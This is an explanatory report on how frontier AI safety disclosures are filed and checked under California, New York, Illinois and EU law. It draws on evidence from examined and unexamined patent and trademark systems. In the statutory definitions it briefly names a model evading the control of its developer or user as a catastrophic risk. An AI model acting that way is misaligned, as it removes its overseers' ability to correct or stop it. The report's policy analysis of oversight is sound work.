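# Self-declared and examined safety disclosures by frontier AI developers: the evidence from patents and trademarks

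## What it means to accept or to examine a filing

A safety disclosure is a document in which an AI company describes how it looks for dangers in its models, what it found, and why it considers a model fit to release. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, at first published these documents voluntarily, but new US state laws now require them. The filings include safety frameworks (a developer's published plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its models), reports on particular models, and incident reports. An official who receives a filing can accept the developer's statement that its model is safe enough or have someone independent test it.

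A self-declared disclosure is a filing that the authorities accept after checking, at most, that it is complete. Nobody tests whether it is true or whether the safety work it describes is good. An examined disclosure is a filing whose content an independent party tests against a standard. That party can reject the filing or report its faults.

### One safety report on both routes

Suppose a developer's staff give its new model 200 planning problems of the kind that someone trying to build a biological weapon would have to solve. The model solves 12 of them, or 6%. The company's own safety framework sets the danger threshold at 20%, so the company concludes in its report that it can release the model.

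On the self-declared route, the company files the report and a clerk checks it against a list of required parts: a description of the tests, the results, and the name of a responsible executive. If a part is missing, the clerk sends the report back. Otherwise the agency publishes it and the company releases the model. Nobody outside the company has looked at the 200 problems, and nobody will unless someone brings a challenge, meaning any test of a filing after acceptance. For example, an employee might tell the regulator that the testers used an early, weaker version of the model, or outside researchers might try similar problems and find that the model solves half of them. The regulator then investigates and, if the report turns out to be false, asks a court for a fine.

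On this route, a company's incentive to file honestly comes almost entirely from the possibility of a later fine. Suppose a false report is worth G to the company, the chance that someone exposes it is p, and the fine is F. A company that cared only about money would file honestly when p × F is larger than G. Lawmakers can raise F or p, and using an examiner is one way to raise p before the model is released.

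The examined route begins with the same filing and clerk's check. The report then goes to an examiner, who might work for the agency or for an outside body carrying out a third-party audit, which is a review of a developer's compliance or safety claims with access to non-public material. The examiner asks for the transcripts, reruns thirty of the problems, and asks why the threshold is 20%. The company answers the objections, corrects a figure, and may run more tests. Depending on the examiner's powers, the process ends in acceptance, rejection or a published list of faults. If the examiner can reject the report, the release waits until the company has satisfied the objections. An examiner who can only report faults cannot stop the release, but customers, journalists and prosecutors can act on the findings. Later challenges and fines remain available in either case, because examiners miss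 things.

An examiner can test a report for completeness, truth or adequacy. A report is complete if it contains every part that the law lists, which a clerk can check in an afternoon. Testing its truth takes access to the company's records, because the examiner has to find out whether the model really solved 12 problems, whether it was the version that the company released, and whether the testers tried hard to get good answers out of it. Even if every figure is right, the safety work might be inadequate, for example because 200 problems are too few or because 20% is a reckless place to draw the line. Judging adequacy takes a standard, which somebody has to write before an examiner can apply it. When an official announces that the agency has "reviewed" a report, the word could refer to any of these tests.

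### One patent application

Patent and trademark offices have accepted some filings without examining them and examined others, and some offices have switched from one approach to the other, so researchers can compare the two. How well invention claims serve as a proxy for safety claims is a separate question, best judged after reviewing that evidence.

A patent is a right to stop other people from commercially exploiting an invention for a limited time, generally 20 years, in return for publishing how it works. The state grants the right, but the owner has to go to court to enforce it. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, calls the owner his own "policeman" for this reason.

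An engineer who has designed a folding bicycle pedal with a magnetic latch can patent it only if it works as a practical product, is novel, and involves an inventive step. According to the Netherlands Enterprise Agency's *Patent application in the Netherlands*, an invention is novel only if nobody, including the inventor, has made it public anywhere in the world before the filing date. The engineer can spoil her own application with a brochure or a talk at a trade fair. An inventive step, which American lawyers call nonobviousness, means that the solution would not have been obvious to a professional in the field.

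Examiners judge both novelty and inventive step against the prior art, which is what was already publicly known. The Congressional Research Service's *Patent Quality and Public Policy*, a 2002 report for the US Congress, counts every book, journal article, leaflet and student thesis, in any language, as potential prior art. So if a forgotten Japanese leaflet showed the same pedal, the engineer's invention would not be new. If the leaflet instead showed a folding pedal with a spring latch, and a furniture catalogue showed a magnetic catch on a cupboard door, her pedal, which combines the two ideas, would be new, but a rival could argue that the combination was obvious. Novelty is close to a matter of fact, but inventive step calls for judgment, so two competent examiners can disagree about it.

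In the Netherlands the engineer would get her patent whatever the leaflet showed, because the Dutch office runs a registration-only system, which grants patents without testing whether they meet the legal conditions. The office does check the form of the application, down to line spacing and margins, and gives her three months to supply anything missing. She must request a search of the prior art within 13 months of filing, or the application expires. She receives the results about nine months after the request. The office publishes the patent 18 months after the filing date and grants it as soon as possible, whatever the search found. A judge examines the content only if a dispute over the patent reaches court. A Dutch government memorandum on Internetconsultatie.nl, the state's consultation website, acknowledges that a patent granted this way offers only limited certainty, though the search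 gives the applicant a first indication of whether it is valid. The government wants to introduce examination. According to *Revision of the Dutch Patent Act*, an article by the patent attorney firm V.O., a bill to do so was with the Council of State for advice in 2026, and the firm expected it to take effect in early 2028.

If the engineer applies instead to the European Patent Office (EPO), the early stages are similar. One section gives the application a filing date and checks its form, a search division reports on the prior art, and the office publishes the application and the search report. The engineer then has to ask for examination, and an examining division checks whether the pedal meets the legal conditions and grants a patent only if it does.

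Examining a patent application seldom ends in a plain yes or no. John King's *Patent Examination Procedures and Patent Quality*, a study of the US patent office, describes examiners as most active at the initial rejection, when they can make an applicant cite more prior art or narrow a claim. An engineer who first claimed every folding pedal with a magnet in it might end up with a patent on one particular latch.

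For nine months after the grant, anyone can file an opposition at the EPO, asking the office to reconsider the patent. A rival who has the Japanese leaflet would submit it then. The opposition division can reject the opposition, keep the patent in an amended form, or revoke it, and the losing side can appeal to a board within the office.

A challenger can make the same complaint in court, where it is called invalidity. The engineer sues a rival for copying her pedal, and the rival answers that the office should never have granted the patent. Under the U.S. statute, which appears in govinfo's *Presumption of validity; defenses*, the court presumes that a patent is valid and the challenger has to prove otherwise. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Microsoft Corp. v. i4i Ltd. Partnership* (2011) kept the standard of proof at "clear and convincing" evidence, which is more demanding than the standard in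 most civil cases, where the court decides which side is more likely right. Granting a patent by mistake therefore makes the mistake harder to correct. If courts ever gave an approved safety report the same presumption, a person harmed by the model would have to overcome the examiner's approval as well as the developer's defense.

### One trademark application

A trademark is a name, logo or other sign that shows buyers whose goods they are getting. The engineer now wants to sell her pedals as "Kestrel".

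Her application to the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) must first meet minimum filing requirements. Some months later it reaches an examining attorney, who searches the office's database for conflicting marks and can refuse a name that is generic (she could not register "Pedal" for pedals) or too close to one that somebody already uses on related goods. The attorney also checks her specimen of use, the evidence that she sells pedals under that name, which is usually a photograph. An applicant who has not started selling can apply based on an intention to use the name, but must show that use before the office will register it. If the attorney objects, the engineer has three months to respond and can pay for three more.

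Once the attorney approves the application, the office announces in a weekly gazette that it plans to register the name. Anyone who expects the registration to harm their business then has 30 days to oppose it. The USPTO's *Application based on use of your trademark in commerce* compares an opposition to a proceeding in federal court, although a panel of administrative judges inside the office decides it. This opposition comes before registration, whereas the EPO hears oppositions after it has granted a patent. An owner who fails to file maintenance documents in later years loses the registration.

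Suppose another company already sells pedals as Kestrel. The American attorney should find the earlier mark and refuse the engineer's application. Examiners at EUIPO, the European Union's trademark office, look on their own initiative only for "absolute" grounds of refusal, which are defects in the sign itself, such as a name that merely describes the goods. Conflicts with earlier marks are "relative" grounds, and the older company has to raise them in an opposition. If it misses the application and doesn't oppose it, EUIPO can register the second Kestrel mark.

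Lebanon goes further towards pure registration. AGIP's *Trademarks in Lebanon*, a guide from an intellectual property firm, calls it a "deposit system". The Lebanese office checks form and absolute grounds and searches for identical earlier marks. But according to Country Index's *Quick Check*, current to April 2026, it may not refuse an application because of the search results, and there is no opposition period. The owner of the older Kestrel mark has to challenge the registration afterwards. Even so, the office does some examination, and a trademark office that does none is hard to find.

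An office has more than two ways to handle a filing. The Congressional Research Service's *Patent Administration* gives US legislators several options for reducing examiners' workload or bringing in outside knowledge: automatic registration of every application, deferred examination, and oppositions by third parties.

### Two errors and four measures

An office makes a wrongful acceptance when it lets through a filing that fails the standard, and a wrongful refusal when it rejects or faults one that meets it. These terms only make sense if there is a right answer. For patents, King takes this to be the ruling a court would make after a comprehensive review of the application. The nearest equivalent for a safety report would be the verdict of a capable investigator with full access and plenty of time.

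Wrongful acceptances hurt people who had no part in the filing. According to the Congressional Research Service, a firm facing a dubious patent may pay for a licence or drop its product because a challenge would cost too much. Wrongful acceptances can also hurt the owner, who may have built a factory in reliance on a patent that a court then strikes down. A wrongful refusal deprives the inventor of her reward. For an AI model, the corresponding harms would be the release of a dangerous model and the withholding of a useful one.

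Whether examination is worthwhile depends on both wrongful acceptances and wrongful refusals. If 10 of 100 filings fail the standard, a registration-only office that accepts them all makes 10 wrongful acceptances and no wrongful refusals. An examining office might catch 7 of the bad filings but refuse 5 of the 90 good ones. If a wrongful acceptance does harm A, a wrongful refusal does harm R, and one examination costs c, then examining is worthwhile when 7A is greater than 5R + 100c. Even this overstates the benefit of examination, because a later challenge would have caught some of those 7 filings anyway. The left-hand side should include only the harm that a challenge would have come too late to prevent.

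The evidence from patent and trademark offices covers cost, gaming, error rates and later litigation, and most of it bears on one or another term of that sum. Cost includes the examiners' salaries, the applicant's fees and the delay. According to Dutch figures from 2021, filing cost €120 and a national search €100, while contesting an infringement in court cost €20,000 to €70,000.

Gaming means getting a filing accepted without meeting the standard behind it, for example by photographing a product the applicant does not sell. Incentives from outside the system encourage it. V.O. points out that larger Dutch companies need a legal right such as a patent to get a lower tax rate on profits from innovation, which makes an unexamined patent attractive.

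Error rates are the hardest to observe because nobody has a list of the right answers. Researchers have to use a stand-in, such as a second examiner's opinion, another office's decision on the same invention, or a court judgment.

Litigation figures are hard to interpret. The Dutch agency reported no more than 25 patent cases a year in court, against roughly 141,000 patents in force. That could mean that few of the patents are bad, or that few people can afford to challenge them in court, and the agency says that most disputes settle before they reach a judge. King adds that the patents on which courts rule probably differ from the rest, so the rate at which courts strike patents down cannot simply be applied to the whole register.

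## What AI safety laws require developers to file, and who checks it

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law requiring frontier developers to describe how they handle the worst risks of their models. The laws rely mainly on self-declared disclosure but differ in who may check a developer's statements. Only Illinois requires a yearly outside audit.

The three state laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year counts as "large" and has heavier duties. The laws cover catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come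 from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

Under the state laws, developers publish the main documents (the safety framework and the report on each model) on their own websites. They send officials mostly incident reports, confidential summaries and contact details.

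### California

The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The framework must describe the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability dangerous, the measures it takes when a model crosses one, and how it reviews those measures before a release. It must also cover the use of outside assessors, protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and the risks of using the model inside the company. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, New York's requirements for frameworks and model reports are identical to California's.

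A developer publishes a transparency report before or when it releases a model. Smaller frontier developers need to give only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. In the earlier example, the company would report that its model solved 12 of 200 weapons-planning problems, against a threshold of 20%, and could release the model immediately, because California does not require an official to review the problems first.

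The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and send that office confidential summaries of its assessments of internal use. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

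Amendments to SB 53 weakened the incentive to file honestly. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The fine F therefore fell by 90%, and the chance p that someone exposes a false report probably fell too, since contractors are among the people who see how a company ran its tests. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, earlier proposals would also have included third-party audits, which SB 53 lacks.

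### New York, and the audit that is not there

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the same public documents as California's law but faster incident reports, due within 72 hours, or 24 if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models to a new office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, or on another schedule that the state accepts.

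No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with that office. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its major owners, and three people for officials to contact. It contains nothing about the model's safety, although it is the only document that can keep a model out of New York. The company renews it every two years, and the penalty for missing or false information is $1,000 a day.

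The office must review incident reports but is not required to review frameworks or transparency reports. It may not even receive the frameworks, since the statute lets the office decide by regulation whether developers must send them. The office is also very new. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported its first full-time hire in September. In November the attorney general, who can sue developers for making false statements or failing to follow their own frameworks, announced a separate AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

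Published accounts disagree about whether New York also requires an audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists an annual audit by an independent third party. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes a single audit when a developer becomes large enough for the law to cover it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no equivalent of the Illinois audit in New York law.

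New York's RAISE Act, in its final form, does not require developers to have an audit, either once or annually. The legislature passed a second act that replaces the 2025 article, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the new article, a developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties, and its transparency report must describe the extent of their involvement. Failing to have an audit is not on the list of violations, although it is on the Illinois list. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* attributes changes in the final version to a wish to align with the California law, which does not require an audit either. The new office can write rules, but the additions that the statute mentions concern reporting and publication, and they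 would be a weak basis for a compulsory audit.

### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The enacted text carries no signing date, and Latham & Watkins give it as 7 July, but Dougherty's report and a photograph of the ceremony both date from the 6th. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when the annual disclosure statements and incident reports begin. The duty to publish and follow a safety framework and the audit requirement both start on 1 January 2028.

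From that date, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, a large frontier developer must each year retain a third party to audit its compliance. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, but may not make the payment or its size depend on the findings. (Whether developers ought to be choosing and paying at all is a question of design, taken up later.)

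The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published in redacted form. The developer may impose security rules to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can require the auditor to read documents on its premises, sign a confidentiality agreement, and accept restrictions on taking notes or on copying, keeping or removing anything. Such rules are reasonable for a document about, say, a model's nerve agent capabilities, but they could make an audit very slow. The Act has no procedure for an auditor who thinks the restrictions are excessive, although the audit report must describe the methodology and the information reviewed. The Act leaves open whether "materials" includes the model itself, which would let the auditor rerun some of the 200 problems.

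The report has to contain:

- a finding on whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for better compliance
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to make the framework stick
- the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them
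- the methodology and the nature of the information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature certifying the results

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions", and send the redacted copy to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but only with redactions. The audit provisions don't require a developer to give the state an unredacted copy, though the legislature evidently thought that officials might one day hold one, because the Act exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the state from public records requests. The developer keeps the unredacted copy for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

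Of the requirements in these laws, a yearly audit by a competent outsider who sees confidential records comes closest to examined disclosure. It still falls well short of patent examination, because the auditor cannot reject anything and checks only whether the developer complies with one section of the Act. That section requires a developer to publish a framework on the listed topics, follow it, issue its transparency reports, send its summaries of internal use, and avoid false statements. The audit does not cover incident reporting, which is in a different section.

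For the company whose framework sets the danger threshold at 20%, the auditor can check that staff ran the promised tests on the right model, that the records show 12 solved problems rather than 40, and that somebody senior reviewed the result before release. If all of that holds, the company has complied. It would also have complied if it had set the threshold at 60%. The audit therefore tests whether the company's disclosure is complete and, to a large extent, whether it is true, but not whether the framework is adequate or the model is safe. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that even if a company did everything in its framework and the evaluator confirmed it, "it's still a risky thing to have out in the world".

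The ban on misleading statements lets the auditor cite slightly more than Wisor's summary implies. If the company tells the public that its model gives no useful help with weapons and the transcripts show otherwise, that is a compliance failure as well as a safety problem, unless the company made the statement reasonably and in good faith. But a company that openly discloses a reckless threshold breaks no rule the auditor could cite.

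The first audit report will also take time, because the framework duty and the audit duty begin on the same day. An auditor hired in January 2028 would have almost no history of compliance with the framework to review, and the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A report covering a full year could hardly appear before 2029.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, secure the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

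The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the detail. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act; those who don't sign have the same duties and must show compliance another way. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories agree to write a framework and, for each model, a report that justifies releasing it, and to give both to the AI Office unredacted. European officials therefore routinely receive a fuller set of documents than an Illinois official can demand from an audit. The public sees much less, mainly summaries.

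The chapter also calls for independent external evaluators to test a model in addition to the developer's own staff. A signatory may go without them if its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory searched for qualified evaluators and found none. These evaluators examine the model itself, which the Illinois auditor may never do. But their work goes into the developer's own report, and they don't certify that the developer kept its promises.

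Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had its full enforcement powers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that has submitted its report can release the model without waiting for an evaluation or approval, so the EU relies on self-declaration but gives the regulator strong powers to challenge it later.

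| Regime | What the developer publishes | What officials receive | Who may test it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Safety framework; report on each model | Incident reports within 15 days; summaries of internal-use risk | Attorney general, by suing | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | As California | Incident reports within 72 hours; summaries of internal-use risk; ownership and contact details | State office must review incident reports; attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day over ownership and contact details |
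| Illinois, from January 2027, with framework and audit from 2028 | As California, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit | As New York, plus the redacted audit | Yearly auditor tests compliance; agency and attorney general must review incident reports; attorney general can sue | As New York |
| EU, with fines since August 2026 | Mainly summaries | Unredacted frameworks and model reports from signatories of the Code; serious incident reports | AI Office can demand documents and evaluate the model; outside evaluators under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

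### What a false filing costs

The last column matters because the fine provides much of the deterrent against lying on the self-declared route. The EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue up to $600 million. New York or Illinois could fine it $1 million for a first violation, which is about 26 minutes of sales. With F at $1 million, a company that cared only about money would lie whenever the lie was worth more than that, even if it were certain to be caught. A lie that let it release a model a week early would surely be worth more than $1 million.

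A public finding that a developer lied about weapons tests would hurt it far more, through lost customers and staff, than any of these fines. But that threat deters lying only if someone can expose it, and under the state laws few people can. The New York and Illinois statutes create no private right of action, so a rival or an injured person cannot sue for a violation, as the owner of the older Kestrel mark or a competitor with a Japanese leaflet could. Employees can go to the authorities, and members of the public can report incidents, which officials "may" review. An auditor is one more person who could expose a false statement, so the Illinois clause is worth having even though it tests so little. A developer could also skip the audit, for which the penalty is also at most $1 million for a first violation.

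Under these laws, only California's attorney general and the AI Office could have acted on a filing so far. The attorney general has had the power to sue for nearly a year, and the AI Office has had enforcement powers for four months. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027. Early inquiries are usually confidential, so, as with the Dutch patent litigation figures, a lack of published cases from either regulator would be weak evidence about the quality of the filings.

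### Voluntary federal measures and pending bills

The United States has no federal statute of this kind. A federal order of 2 June 2026 covers voluntary review of models before release. On 29 September, the White House and six companies reached an accord called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI.

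According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and create a board committee to read the auditors' reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that nobody can sue to enforce it.

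The September text had no dates, but in December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the first meeting of its board committee. There is no deadline for auditors to finish their work.

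Oddly, the companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors would presumably use to judge the controls. In principle the accord sets a better test than the Illinois Act does, since whether a control works is closer to adequacy than whether a company followed its own plan. In practice each company writes its own minimum standards, and an auditor who finds fault reports to a committee of that company's board.

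The accord leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later. A pending federal bill would require independent audits, and a proposed Assure Act appeared in California in December 2026. Developers have no duties under either proposal.

A developer may comply with part of the Illinois Act by complying with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state agency has designated, but only if the federal document requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's. The federal audits would have to cover the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, a broader scope than the audit Illinois itself requires. A voluntary accord does not seem to qualify. New York has a similar clause that covers only incident reporting and has no audit condition.

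### Who wanted mandatory audits

Before Illinois acted, California lawmakers left out an audit clause and New York enacted its final law without one. Illinois kept its clause despite an objection from TechNet, a coalition of technology executives. TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee on 20 May 2026 that the bill would have private firms making "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety compliance without national standards or certification. The Senate passed the bill the next day by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it on 27 May by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

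OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill with its audit clause. Dougherty reports their support for the bill as a whole, so they may not have wanted the audits, and the large developers would have preferred a single federal framework to differing state ones. In September, both were among the six companies that promised the White House they would hire auditors.

Linero thought the audit called for too much judgment, while Wisor thought it stopped short of the judgment that matters. The text of the Act favors Wisor's view, because checking a company against its own published plan is one of the less subjective tasks an auditor can be given. But Linero's point about standards still holds. The Act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which accountants have had generations to develop, but nobody has yet agreed what a competent audit of a frontier developer looks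 like. Wisor's next step, in which outsiders would judge whether a model is ready for release, would need such standards far more than the Illinois audit does.

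## Countries that began or stopped examining applications

No AI safety law has been in force long enough to show whether examination improves what companies file. Patent systems have a much longer record, and several governments have started or stopped examining patent applications. Some later reversed the decision.

### The United States, 1793 to 1836

The U.S. Patent Act of 1790 required a form of examination. The Secretary of State, the Secretary of War and the Attorney General judged each application, and any two of them could grant a patent. This was a heavy burden on the three officials, and Congress replaced the law in 1793. For the next 43 years, the State Department granted a patent to anyone who paid the fee and filled in the papers correctly.

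Senator John Ruggles gave a full contemporary account of the results in *Senate Report Accompanying Senate Bill No. 239*, which he presented in April 1836 in support of a bill to bring examination back. The department had issued an average of 26 patents a year in the 1790s and 535 a year in the ten years before the report. In the first three months of 1836 it issued 274. The total had reached 9,731, more than double the number granted in England or France over the same period.

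Ruggles told the Senate that a "considerable portion" of these patents were void. Copyists, he said, would study the models that inventors had deposited and the office displayed, change some trivial detail, and apply for their own patent in the next room, where nobody had the power to refuse them. They toured the country selling the rights by state, county or township to buyers who had no means of checking them. Others patented things that had long been in public use and threatened to sue anyone who would not pay. Ruggles reported an estimate that people paid several hundred thousand dollars a year for void patents.

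The fraud worked because a worthless patent carried the same government seal as a sound one. A judge complained in 1826 that patent owners could silence any objection by showing people the seal. The American AI laws avoid some of this problem by having developers publish safety reports on their own websites, without a state seal. A regulator that published unexamined reports under its own name would lend them some of its credibility.

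Ruggles was arguing for a bill, and he counted neither the void patents nor the lawsuits that he said were increasing "in an alarming degree". His report is good evidence of how people cheated, but not of how often they did. The large number of patents had other causes too. Ruggles himself credited the growth of American manufacturing after the War of 1812. The low fee must also have mattered, because his figures imply that it was about $30, compared with $585 in England. English officials did not test inventions for novelty either, yet they granted only 145 patents a year in the decade before 1830.

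The Patent Act of July 1836 gave the Patent Office power to refuse inventions that were not new, with a right of appeal. Ruggles expected applicants to accept nineteen decisions out of twenty, and he hoped examination would "put an end to litigation before it begins". But patent lawsuits multiplied in the mid-1800s as the economy grew and patents became more valuable. In 1961 the office started its first official quality program, after a study found that half of the litigated patents that reached appeal had failed. Examination removed the crudest fraud, since people who copied an invention could no longer be sure of getting a patent, but many doubtful patents still got through.

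### The Netherlands after 1995

The Dutch government stopped examining patent applications because its patent office was receiving too few of them. The office had examined applications since 1910 and had a high reputation abroad. But from the late 1970s, the European Patent Office (EPO) offered inventors one examined application for many countries, and filings at the Dutch office fell from 15,267 in 1975 to 2,991 in 1990, according to *Abolishing extensive examination as an element of the patent granting process* (van Zonneveld, 2021), a bachelor's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam. A committee calculated that the office needed at least 750 filings a year to keep its staff busy, and the government expected filings to keep falling.

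The 1995 act kept a national patent for small firms that did not need protection abroad, but removed the examination. Applicants could choose a six-year patent with no search of the prior art or a 20-year patent with one. Filings then stabilized, with no return of former applicants and no surge in low-quality applications. There were 2,651 filings in 1995, and the register holds 34,504 national patents filed between 1995 and 2009, or about 2,300 a year.

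Van Zonneveld tested whether patent quality declined by comparing how long patents filed in 1995–1999, 2000–2004 and 2005–2009 survived. She used lifespan as her measure because owners must pay a rising annual fee from the fourth year and will presumably stop when the patent is no longer worth it. She found no significant difference between the three groups, so there is no sign that applicants learned to exploit the new rules over time. But all the patents were filed after the reform and none were examined, so the comparison cannot show whether quality dropped in 1995. Lifespan also measures commercial value rather than validity. A patent that a court would strike down may still be well worth renewing if it deters competitors.

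Under this system, a bad patent can survive until someone takes its owner to court. A private inventor held a Dutch patent on vehicle licence plates with a built-in RFID chip, a small tag that a reader can identify by radio. The RDW, the government body that registers Dutch licence plates, asked the patent office whether the patent was valid. The office, which had granted the patent without testing it, advised that it was invalid. The RDW sued, and on 17 November 2021 the District Court of The Hague annulled the patent in *RDW v Romkens*. Kluwer Patent Blog blames the registration system for letting through low-quality, do-it-yourself applications like this one.

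Reaching an answer in the case took an opinion from the patent office, a lawsuit and a challenger that could afford to sue, though an examiner might have given the same answer at the start. One case can't show how common such patents are, and the national litigation figures don't help much. The roughly 141,000 patents in force in the Netherlands must be mostly European ones that the EPO examined, because the Dutch office would need about sixty years to grant that many at 2,300 a year.

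The closest thing to an error rate comes from Switzerland, where the office has also granted patents without testing novelty or inventive step. Van Zonneveld cites an estimate by Thompson (2016) that between 84% and 90% of Swiss national patents would probably not survive examination at the EPO. This probably overstates what examination would prevent, because inventors with strong inventions tend to go to the EPO, which leaves the weaker ones in the national register. Many of the owners would also have received a narrower patent instead of none, as with the folding pedal.

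The Dutch patent act of 1995 was meant to give small firms a cheap and simple route to a patent. The Dutch government's policy paper *Modernisering Rijksoctrooiwet 1995* says that small firms still often find the patent system too hard to use, and that a more certain right would help them attract investors and sell licences. The government's bill to restore examination is therefore also meant to help small firms.

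Other governments are also moving toward examination. The French patent office can refuse applications filed since 22 May 2020 for lack of inventive step, whereas previously it could refuse only those that were plainly not new. It also began hearing oppositions that spring, so if French patents improved, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible. The Swiss parliament voted in March 2024 to let applicants request a full examination while keeping the unexamined patent. South Africa's office registers patents without examining them, but a 2018 government policy proposes phasing in examination.

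### Utility models in Japan and South Korea

Many countries offer a utility model, a patent for a smaller invention, such as an improved shape for a tool handle. It usually lasts about ten years and requires less inventiveness than a full patent. Governments are often tempted to skip examination because a small invention may be out of fashion before an examiner reviews it.

Japan examined utility models from 1905 until the end of 1993. Filings peaked at more than 200,000 in 1987 and fell to 77,101 in 1993, according to the Japan Patent Office's *Outline of Utility Model System* (2006). The government wanted to grant rights quickly for products with short lives and to relieve its examiners, who had a long backlog. From 1 January 1994, the office registered utility models after checking only their form and a few basic requirements.

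Filings fell even though the right had become easier to get. They dropped below 10,000 by 2000, and JPO (2016) counted 6,860 in 2015. When the office surveyed applicants about why they did not use the new system, the most common reason was that the right was unexamined and might not hold up, which 40% of large firms, 34% of small and medium-sized firms and 25% of individuals gave. Fewer complained about the term, which the 1993 law had cut from ten years to six. The government restored the ten-year term in 2005, but filings kept falling in most years after 2006.

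The survey also found that 72% of large firms applied for ordinary patents, which the office examines, for the kind of invention that they used to protect as a utility model. They chose this slower and more expensive route because they wanted a right that other people would take seriously. An AI developer with good safety work might welcome an examiner for the same reason, since its report would otherwise look much like a careless competitor's.

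Japan did keep a safeguard. The owner of a utility model cannot enforce it without first getting a technical opinion from the patent office, in which an examiner assesses whether the invention is new and inventive. The office wrote 451 of these in 2015, about one for every 15 applications, so examiners spent time only on the few rights for which someone requested an opinion.

South Korea tried something similar for seven years. In the mid-1990s its patent office took 37 months to examine an application, longer than the American, Japanese or European offices, and small firms were losing interest in utility models. From July 1999 the office registered utility models without examining them first. Owners who wanted to enforce one had to request an evaluation, after which the office maintained or cancelled the registration. Filings rose for a few years, then fell.

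The Korean patent office (KIPO) went back to examining before registration in October 2006. Its page *Current utility model system* explains that applicants had abused registration without examination, the procedure had become complicated, and examiners had become less efficient. Quick registration had also lost its main advantage, because the office had made ordinary examination much faster by hiring more examiners and contracting out prior art searches. (By 2021 ordinary examination took about a year.) Critics of registration would expect the abuse, but the change in speed is the more useful lesson, because Korea had dropped examination for being slow and then made it faster.

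Utility models did not recover under either rule. Filings fell even faster after 2006 than before, and Korea registered only 1,817 utility models in 2021. Korean industry had moved to bigger inventions, and universities preferred patents because the government used patent counts when awarding research funds.

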